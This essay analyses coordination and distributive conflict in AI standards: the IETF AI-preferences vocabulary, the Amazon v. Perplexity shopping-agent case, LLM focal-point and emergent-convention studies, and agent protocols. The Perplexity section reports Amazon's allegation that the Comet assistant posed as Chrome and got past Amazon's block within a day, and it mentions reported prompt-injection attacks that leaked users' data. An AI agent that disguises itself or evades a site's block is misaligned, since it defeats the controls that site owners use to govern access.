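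Most of the argument that followed was about the vocabulary. Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that definitions took up much of the group's discussion over nearly two years. At the end of April 2026, the listing *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts* showed a vocabulary draft that was a few days old and an attachment draft last revised in October 2025.

The attachment draft caused less argument, but it wasn't finished either. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, one participant wrote that the group had set it aside to make progress on the vocabulary. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) include a plan to restart the attachment discussion in June.

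### The fight over a category for AI use

The dispute surfaced at a two-day meeting in London in July 2025. The fullest account is Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025). Open Future has a stake in the dispute, since its Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary and the draft grew out of its proposal, but its note gives both sides' reasons.

Supporters of a category for inference argued that publishers want to control how AI systems use their work, and that such uses will be central to new business models. They added that other standards already let publishers state a preference about inference, so a vocabulary that left it out would be incompatible with those standards. Opponents replied that a category covering every use of a page by a trained model was far too broad. It could give a website a say over AI-generated captions for deaf users or an AI tool that reformats a page.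 Copyright exceptions and accessibility law protect many of these uses.

The draft described preferences as non-binding, but the opponents expected lawmakers to make them binding later. They pointed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, whose signatories commit to following robots.txt. Open Future thinks this fear is overstated, because the relevant provision covers only training.

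The editors tried to help by adding a list of those who might properly ignore a preference, including users with accessibility needs, archives and universities. Open Future reports that this had no noticeable effect on the opposition. The opponents could have been misstating their preferences, with AI companies using disabled users as cover. But honest objectors would also have persisted, because the stated fear was of future laws, and a technical draft cannot bind a legislature.

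In a message reproduced by Open Future, the chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, told the group on 8 August 2025 that they found it "difficult to see a path to consensus in the foreseeable future". They told the editors to remove the category, by then renamed "AI use", for the time being. They believed the group already agreed on the training categories and was getting close to agreement on search.

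They were too hopeful. In September they issued a last call, the final invitation to object before a group sends a document onward. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants raised fundamental issues, which forced the group to reconsider its approach. The call ended on 18 September. Five days later, the responsible area director moved the deadlines for both documents from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the history page of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

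One objection was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Publishers care about what someone does with their work, so asking whether a site allows AI is a bit like asking whether it allows the Python programming language. At a meeting in Zürich that autumn, participants therefore tried defining categories by what users see. "AI output" would cover anything an AI system generates from a page and presents to its users. "Search" would cover output that links to the page and shows only verbatim excerpts.

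Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* reports that a search provider then told the group that even traditional search needs models trained on the pages in its index. A publisher that allowed search but refused all training would be asking for something the provider couldn't deliver. The group responded by letting the search category include whatever training the search results require. Members could not agree to call the category "search", because they meant different things by the word, so they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder. The label would have shaped what publishers thought they were agreeing to, although labels are normally the most arbitrary part of a standard.

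The next version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), published on 1 December, dropped "AI output" and kept only the production of foundation models and search. In March 2026, Nottingham said that the group had "taken a lot of the contentious terms out of the vocabulary" (IETF, 2026). The minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), from the same month, show that two participants objected to the omission and that one of them called use at inference "the central issue".

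The next version, dated 28 April (Keller and Thomson, 2026), opens with a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS of the Working Group either in whole or part". Notes repeat the warning above the section that explains what a statement of preference is and the section that defines the categories, but not above the section on syntax, which specifies that "y" means allow and "n" means disallow.

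The IETF met in Vienna in July. On 19 August, Keller and Thomson published a version that kept the warning and the same two categories, with new wording for training. Cooper reported on 4 November that participants had made progress on defining training, though some wording was still open. After longer and more heated discussion, they had also mostly agreed, provisionally, on a definition of search. They were still arguing about AI use. Both documents had therefore missed the postponed deadline too.

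The chairs' message of 25 November, sent after that month's IETF meeting, reports no breakthrough. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, Nottingham (2026) writes for both chairs that participants have increasingly raised questions about antitrust law, and that the chairs will treat sustained argument about it as out of scope and disruptive. The group probably wouldn't need this warning if it only had a file format left to choose.

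### Conflict, or just hard definitions?

A simpler explanation for the delay is that the terms are hard to define. The March minutes support this. Participants struggled to say what counts as AI, how large a "large" model is, and when a company stops producing a model and starts using it. One pointed out that all search now uses AI and only the presentation of results differs.

Participants also disagreed about cases that anyone can understand without a definition of AI, so definitions were not the whole problem. For example, a chatbot might fetch this morning's article and summarise it for a reader who then never visits the newspaper's site. Some participants wanted publishers to have a standard way to refuse this, and others wanted the vocabulary to cover only training.

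Redrafting also affected the three categories differently. For training, the editors dropped the reference to "foundation models", which ended the argument about size. By August 2026 their definition covered using content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates content, and most of the disagreement had gone. For search, redrafting worked because each side got something it wanted: publishers got a category that excludes summaries, and search companies got permission to train the models that search needs. For AI use, the group tried the names "inference", "use", "output" and "input" without settling on one. This pattern fits a conflict of interest better than a shortage of good definitions. But AI use is also the broadest of the three categories, so it would probably have been the hardest to define even if everyone's interests had aligned.

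The dispute over AI use is less clearly a distributive conflict in the strict sense, which requires every party to prefer the other side's answer to its own fallback. Suppose an AI company's payoff is 1 from today's mixture of private controls, 3 from a shared vocabulary without the AI-use category and 2 from one with it. The share of its gain in dispute is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and it would accept either vocabulary. If the company expects courts or legislators to make refusals binding, the vocabulary with the category might be worth only 0 to it. The share in dispute is then (3 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 1.5, and the company would rather have no shared vocabulary than one with the category. Both types of company would have argued against the category in London. Because it was removed in August 2025, no company had to reveal whether it would have accepted a vocabulary that included it.

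The quiet around the attachment draft has other explanations too. Its "Content-Usage" line takes its values from the vocabulary, so there was little point in finishing the draft while those values kept changing. People may also have ignored it because they were busy elsewhere, not because they were indifferent.

Events in late 2026 make the indifference look less secure. On 30 October, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed another way to attach a preference. A site would write ordinary robots.txt rules addressed to a made-up crawler name that stands for AI training. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support at about the same time, although the proposal was one person's submission and the working group had not yet considered it. Its advantage, Cooper explains, is that many crawlers already in service could read these rules sooner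 than they could read a new kind of line. This is the investment problem, because either method would have done before anyone had built anything, but companies with deployed crawlers now have a reason to prefer the one that suits those crawlers.

Publishers had a different complaint. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR said that the platforms were forcing a de facto standard that "falls far short of what those content owners require". He objected to how the companies had acted and to what the signal leaves out, since it covers only training. Replacing Kelley's syntax with the "Content-Usage" line would not satisfy him, which is a sign that the technical question is bundled with a dispute.

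The dispute about AI use then resurfaced in the companies' own products. Google already has a control, Google-Extended, that governs both training and grounding in its Gemini apps. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that Google will treat the new signal as a refusal of Google-Extended unless a site specifies otherwise. A publisher that only wants to stop training could therefore lose its citations and clicks in Gemini's answers. Microsoft lets sites decide about training and grounding separately, so the same line in robots.txt will have different effects at the two companies.

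Preferences about AI use also affect people who have no website on which to state one. The December 2025 draft still named people with accessibility needs, archives and educational institutions among those who might have good reason to ignore a preference. The April 2026 version replaced this list with a general mention of the public interest. In June, Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that journalists, researchers and watchdog organisations depend on automated access to public pages. Some participants had been making similar points in the working group for a year, so these parties had not been entirely forgotten, but a table with one column for publishers and one for AI companies would have left them out.

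### Splitting the question in practice

The charter split the question in the right place, but the group lost the benefit by giving both halves the same deadline and then delaying the easier half while it worked on the harder one. The vocabulary draft requires software to ignore any label it doesn't know, so the group could have finished the "Content-Usage" line in 2025 with a single label for training, or even a dummy label for testing, and added others as it agreed on them. Publishers would have gained little at first, but crawler operators would have had one format to build for, a year or more before four large companies committed to another.

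Before settling the technical questions, someone has to check that the parties really are indifferent to the answers, because technical details can favour one side. When two statements about the same page conflict, the vocabulary draft applies the more restrictive one, which is convenient for programmers but also slightly favours publishers. The draft does not specify what a company should assume when a site has stated no preference, which matters a great deal because most sites will never state one. Under Kelley's proposal, a site that already blocks all crawlers has still not stated a preference about training. These details belong with the disputed questions, even though they appear among the syntax rules.

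Splitting the issues can also hurt the weaker side. AI companies may value a training opt-out as a way to satisfy regulators, and once they have it, they may feel less pressure to agree to anything about inference. Publishers who suspect this have a reason to insist on negotiating the two together, and doing so doesn't mean they misunderstand the kind of question they face. The parties can settle a timestamp format separately without anyone losing bargaining power, because no one would have made concessions to get it.

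The disputed half should be labeled as disputed, with a note on which answers are in contention, who prefers each one and why, and what each party will do if the group never agrees. A warning that nothing in a document has consensus is accurate, but a developer can't learn from it that "n" for disallow is safe to build while the category for AI use may never exist. The August 2026 draft does leave room for a later settlement. It allows a future category to contain an existing one, provided that whoever adds it explains how to resolve the overlap. The April version had forbidden this, which would have ruled out a general category for AI use that included search.

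## When one side prefers no shared rule: must a shopping agent identify itself?

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity gives better evidence of how a company behaves when it would rather have no shared rule than the other side's. The argument over AI preferences never showed whether any company had that preference. Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and stay out of any store that refuses them, while Perplexity wants stores to treat its assistant as they would treat the user who sent it.

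### Amazon's rule and Perplexity's rule

The conflict began before Comet existed. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's assistant shopping there while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. This is Amazon's account, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant presented itself.

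Browsers send websites a short text, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Perplexity could have used this text to show when its assistant was active, but Amazon could then have used it to block the assistant.

Amazon argues that a store can protect its customers only if it knows which visitors are agents. Kaba wrote that Comet may miss the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. He also cited reports that attackers could trick Comet into giving up private data. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision not to take part.

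Perplexity compares its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company argued Comet's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity warned in its appeal brief that platforms could otherwise use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install.

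Perplexity also thinks Amazon has an unstated motive, which Jones Day (2026) summarises as suppressing a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. An agent can ignore sponsored listings, and PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at roughly $68.6 billion in 2025. Amazon also launched its own AI agents that year. But its complaints about security and service could be sincere as well. Whether the dispute is pure coordination or distributive conflict depends only on how much Amazon loses, for whatever reason, when unidentified agents shop in its store.

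### From the injunction to the amended complaint

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported the next day. The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

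On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that kept causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found an agent's access to an account may be illegal if the website prohibits it, even with the user's permission. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

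Three appeals judges vacated the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) relies on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers.

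The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person or an organisation, so the assistant, as a tool, could not be the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity could still have accessed Amazon through it, but access means entering a computer system, and the judges found that viewing screenshots and sending instructions was not entry. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, they also had to resolve any real ambiguity against liability. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

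The judges found only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far. They did not decide that Perplexity has a right to shop on Amazon, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. They left open tort claims and whether a company with more control over its agent, or with other facts against it, might be liable. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, lists breach of contract, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and unfair competition among the theories still available. Wilson Sonsini, another firm, adds interference with business relations and the ban on circumventing digital locks.

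These other claims can matter even when a CFAA argument fails. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's CFAA argument in the same appeals court in 2022. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ ended the case by accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August decision rested on which computers contacted which, so Amazon seems to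 be disputing the facts behind it.

At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity employees, might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had cut part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). More than a year after Amazon sued, there was still no final ruling on whether a shopping agent must identify itself.

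### How a fallback changes the class

Suppose "identify and accept refusal" gives the platform 3 and the agent's developer 1, while "act as the user" gives the platform 1 and the developer 3. The developer gets 1 under the first rule assuming that some platforms will admit its agent once they can recognise it. These payoffs look like a more extreme version of the offer game, but whether the parties are in distributive conflict depends on what each would get without a shared rule.

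| Platform's fallback | Developer's fallback | Rules that beat both fallbacks | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Identify and accept refusal | Common interest in the one remaining rule |
| 2 | 1.5 | None | No common interest in a shared rule |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | Distributive conflict |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Act as the user | Common interest in the one remaining rule |

Without a shared rule, the platform tries to block the agent. If blocking is worth 2 to it, it has no reason to accept "act as the user", which is worth only 1. Committing first worked in the offer game, but it fails here because the platform would keep blocking.

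The developer's fallback depends on how much it can earn despite the blocks. If the blocks work and leave it with 0.5, it should accept the platform's rule. If it can evade them often enough to earn 1.5, neither rule gives both sides more than their fallbacks. The second case resembles August 2025, when Amazon was blocking Comet and Perplexity was getting around the block. A standards committee that asked the two companies to compromise would have misunderstood the problem, since each may have preferred continuing the fight to accepting the other's rule.

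If a court ruling lowered the platform's fallback to 0.5, the platform would have a reason to accept "act as the user". If the developer's fallback were also 0.5, the two companies would be in distributive conflict, even though neither had changed its view of the two rules. The share in dispute for each would be (3 − 1)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8, compared with one-third in the offer game, so the negotiation would still be hard.

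A real ruling might not have this effect, because the same ruling usually moves the two fallbacks in opposite directions. If the platform can no longer keep agents out, the developer's agent can shop freely without any agreement. The developer's fallback might then rise to 1.5 or more, which would rule out "identify and accept refusal". Distributive conflict arises only if having no rule is bad for both companies at once. For example, the platform might be paying for detection systems that miss half the agents, while the developer loses customers because its agent fails half the time.

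The August decision probably didn't lower Amazon's fallback as far as 0.5. The judges took away one legal option but did not order Amazon to admit any agent. On 20 September Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. According to Constantin, Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing. Users saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. So Amazon could still detect at least some unidentified agents and act on its terms of service. But those terms bind its customers, and Amazon may lose customers if it punishes them for using an agent.

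Amazon's continued litigation doesn't show how good its fallback is. A company would keep suing if it preferred blocking to Perplexity's rule, but also if its fallback had become poor and it hoped to improve it. Better evidence would be a negotiation in which Amazon accepted unidentified agents in return for something else.

Technology, like law, can change the class of the game. Better detection raises the platform's fallback, and agents that move through a page more like people lower it. Ropes & Gray advises developers that they can reduce their legal risk by keeping the user's device as the point of contact with other companies' systems, and it advises websites to strengthen their terms and bot detection. Each side can improve its own fallback by following this advice, but if both do, they may have less reason to agree on a rule.

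Some changes in a fallback leave the class unchanged. If the platform's fallback rises from 0.5 to 0.9, both rules remain acceptable, although the platform's share in dispute increases from 0.8 to about 0.95. A rise to 1.1 makes "act as the user" unacceptable. Anyone who classifies a question like this should therefore write down the assumed fallbacks and check them again after a major ruling or a change in the technology.

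### A shared way to prove identity

One objection to this analysis is that the companies may have a common interest that isn't apparent from the two rules. Even if they disagree about whether an agent must identify itself, both could benefit from a reliable way for it to do so. Kaba made a similar suggestion for Amazon, writing that stores and agent developers "should share a common interest in improving customer shopping experience" and that openness makes discussion between them possible.

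A user-agent string is poor proof of identity because any program can put any text in it. A digital signature is much harder to fake because producing a valid one requires a secret key. The developer keeps this key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The IETF published a general method for signing web requests in 2024 and has since set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to apply the idea to automated visitors.

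The choice of signature format is close to pure coordination between a store that wants to admit some agents and a developer whose agent it would admit. Both want to keep impostors out, and before either has built anything, neither has much reason to care how the agent encodes its signature or where the developer publishes its key. They can settle this part separately, as with the AI preference vocabulary.

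But a better format, even one that prevented forgery, would not have resolved Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Amazon was asking for a line of text showing that the assistant was active, which Perplexity could already have provided. Perplexity had reason to expect that Amazon would use this information to refuse the assistant, since Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store.

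The companies might also disagree about what a signature should prove. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that a browser agent shares the user's logged-in session because it has to carry out transactions as the user. Amazon therefore already knows which customer's account is in use, but it wants to know which company's software is operating it. Perplexity could support a signature proving that the customer had authorised the purchase but oppose one that named Perplexity. Choosing between these signatures is part of the dispute over the two rules, even if engineers treat it as a detail of the format.

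Even a voluntary format can change the fallbacks. Once most shopping agents sign their requests, an unsigned visitor that behaves like software looks more suspicious, and a store can block it with less risk of turning away a human customer. If that raised the platform's fallback from 0.5 to 1.5, the platform would no longer accept "act as the user". A developer that expects stores to refuse its agent therefore has a reason to resist the format.

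## Settling a question where any shared answer will do

When developers don't care which answer they share, they only need to all expect the same one. They can follow a precedent, have somebody announce an answer publicly, adopt the first proposal that works, or each choose the answer that stands out. None of these methods requires them to decide which answer is best.

### Why speed and publicity matter

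Suppose a shared timestamp format is worth 1 a year to each developer, and six months of discussion might produce a format worth 1.02. Each developer loses 0.5 during the delay, and the better format would take 25 years to make up that loss. Meanwhile, some developers will build with whatever format they like, and then they will no longer be indifferent about which one is chosen. If the better format might be worth 1.5, it would make up the loss in one year, so the discussion would be worthwhile. But the developers would then be looking for a format they all prefer, which is more an engineering question than a coordination one.

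Publicity matters because developers who hear of a format privately can't tell whether the others have heard of it too. If ten developers each independently adopt it with probability 0.9, all ten adopt it only 35% of the time, and the odds fall further if doubt about the others makes any of them less likely to adopt it.

Following precedent usually takes the least work, because the code and the expectations already exist. *Evolution of language*, a study at eBay's data laboratory, notes that the link between an object and a word is arbitrary, but once it is established everyone has reason to use the word in the accepted way. Precedent fails as a guide when there are two. For example, a developer whose agents write receipts may look to the calendar strings in email, while one whose agents write server logs may look to counts of seconds.

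A public announcement can settle which precedent to follow. The announcer doesn't need any power to punish, because developers already benefit from using the same format as everyone else. But this works only if people listen to a single announcer. If two bodies announced different formats on the same day, developers still wouldn't know which one others would use.

Adopting the first workable proposal avoids having to choose an announcer. It requires a public, dated list, so that everyone agrees which proposal came first, and a test of "workable", such as two developers' agents exchanging messages successfully. A proposer could slip in a detail that favours itself. A short period for objections guards against this, provided objectors have to name a party who would do better under a rival format, rather than just say they dislike the design.

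The remaining method needs no communication. When two people must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking, all hundred matches are equivalent in game theory, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called answers that stand out in this way focal points. They help most when developers have never been in contact, or when their agents meet a situation that no specification covers. But more than one answer can stand out, as in this example, so two people can still choose different numbers.

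### Do language models find the same answers obvious?

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham in a study published in 2010. Each city had 14 questions, each with a short list of options, such as five times of the week. The instructions had three versions: choose an option ("pick"), guess a partner's choice ("guess"), or try to match a partner who is also trying to match ("coordinate"). The researchers ran every question 90 times per model, with the options in three random orders. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, most of them well behind the leading models of late 2026.

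They scored the answers with a coordination index, the probability that two participants drawn at random chose the same option. If n participants answer and m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers choosing each option, the index is the sum of m(m − 1) over the options, divided by n(n − 1). Suppose ten participants face five options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2, so these participants match twice as often as people choosing at random. If all ten agreed, the normalised index would be 5.

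The table shows average normalised scores for people and for two families of models.

| | People | Llama (three models) | Qwen (two models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' biggest lead is under "pick", where nobody was trying to match. That lead probably comes from how alike the models are, since a model asked the same question 90 times tends to repeat itself, while people follow their own tastes. When the task changes from picking to coordinating, people's scores rise by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while neither family of models gains more than 0.3. People seem to set their tastes aside and look for what others will choose, and the models do much less of this.

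A developer that didn't know whose agent its own would meet would have to pool all seven models. Together, the models are competitive with people in Amsterdam but clearly behind in Nottingham. The results for single model families in Nottingham are less certain, because the scores above put Llama ahead of people, while the paper's discussion of the family results describes people as still ahead on guessing and coordinating.

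The models did worst on questions where people relied on everyday knowledge. Asked to coordinate on Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Offered five prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime in the list.

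Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse, though they tested this only on the two GPT-oss models, whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. Since the order was random, another copy would often see a different option first. This failure makes sense in a pure coordination game, because the payoffs give no reason to prefer one shared answer over another, and longer reasoning can turn up more ways for an answer to be special.

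The models' score on the times of the week rose to 4.74 out of 5 when they were told that they were from Nottingham and were coordinating with a person from Nottingham. The original prompt had described the partner as another language model, so the new prompt changed two things at once, and it's hard to say which mattered more. The models still failed to agree on a list of four American states and Ontario, from which people chose Florida. When told to pick the odd one out, the models agreed almost unanimously on Ontario, which would not have helped them match the people.

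A group of models can have a strong focal point that people don't share. Mixing answers from GPT-oss-120B with people's answers to the Nottingham questions lowered the coordination score by 0.87 compared with people alone. With the Nottingham prompt, the score still fell by 0.49. A developer could use such a prompt to give agents a common point of reference, but other developers would have to use a similar one, so somebody would still need to publish it.

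### Conventions that arise through repeated meetings

Agents that fail to match the first time may learn to match later. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each round the program paired agents at random, and each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

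Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the four models took about 15 rounds, with each agent having a few meetings per round on average. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

The letters were equally good, but the groups favoured some over others, even when single agents showed no preference. The researchers call this effect collective bias and traced it in Llama 3.1 with only the letters Q and M available. An agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. After a match it almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. By the third meeting it chose M about 56% of the time, because it treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85% of the time. With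 the letters reversed, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. M then became more common, and more likely to succeed, with each later meeting.

The researchers also planted agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that it takes about 25% of the group. For the models, the figure ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the group had settled on its favoured letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter with no planted agents at all. A few outsiders might therefore easily change a convention that appears stable among one developer's agents, whether by accident or on purpose.

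Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models discovered anything. They argue that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last successful letter, which makes later matches on that letter more likely. They also argue that the models may be repeating what they have read about such games. When they described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, most identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was best. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

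In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues grant that contamination from training data is a real problem but point out that the models all assumed they had one partner. Advice to stick with the first success is right for two players, but in a larger group it would keep the whole group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. Knowing how these games usually end also wouldn't help a model choose a letter, or explain why some groups dropped a convention that was working.

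The reply is convincing on collective bias but less so on convergence, because a model trained on text about coordination games could still adapt sensibly to new partners. It hardly matters to a developer whether its agents converge by recalling that text or by working out a convention themselves, unless the task looks unlike anything in the literature, and the experiment doesn't test that case.

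A bigger limitation is that every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to pairs of words and four models, again without mixing the models. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents converged on "his", even though single agents from the four models had shown almost the same initial preferences. Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size nearly all of them settled on the same word every time. Two developers using different models could each see perfect agreement in tests with thousands of their own agents, then find that one developer's agents disagree with the other's when they meet.

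### Training agents for partners they have never met

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem before language models were common. They often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. To test whether agents can work with partners they haven't trained with, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

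*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine and score 1 with their training partners. But separate training runs settle on different levers, so agents from different runs match only about one time in nine. They would score much higher if they both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one they can identify without arbitrary labels.

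Other-play trains agents to find answers of this kind. It starts from a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game essentially unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same score. During training, the program relabels the game at random for each player. An agent therefore can't do well by learning "always pull lever three", because its partner's lever three may be a different lever. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ in the list.

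Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. The top score is 25. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second". Other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32, and combining it with another training technique raised it to 22.07. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

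Other-play needs something that sets one answer apart. If two timestamp formats are interchangeable, a developer who ignores their names can only pick at random and will match half the time. A third, clumsier format worth 0.9 would then be the better choice, like the tenth lever. But developers can read the names of formats, and focal points depend on such labels, so ignoring them discards useful information. The method is better suited to signals that agents invent during training, which no outsider has seen.

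The developers also have to agree to use other-play, and that agreement is itself a convention, though it can cover many games. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in programming would spoil the result. They built 22 versions of the algorithm for a cooperative game called Yokai and discarded the 11 that played badly even with their training partners. Agents from the remaining versions scored an average of 4.85 with agents from other versions and 4.89 with separately trained agents from their own, so the differences did no measurable harm. However, one team wrote all the versions, and companies working separately might interpret the same description in ways this team didn't think to test.

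### How agent message formats came together

Commercial developers have mostly relied on public specifications. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. It specifies how an agent describes what it can do, and how another agent gives it a task and tracks its progress. IBM merged its rival format, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A that August. By then Google had handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The first stable version followed in March 2026. In August 2026, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a newer body within the Linux Foundation whose backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

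This was probably in part a pure coordination question, and companies settled it quickly. IBM gave up its separate format only four months after A2A appeared. Cisco had also started an earlier project, AGNTCY, for discovery and communication between agents. In the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), a Cisco engineer calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and sees opportunity in richer ways for agents to convey meaning and interact. A company that expects to compete on what agents do with messages has little reason to fight over the message format.

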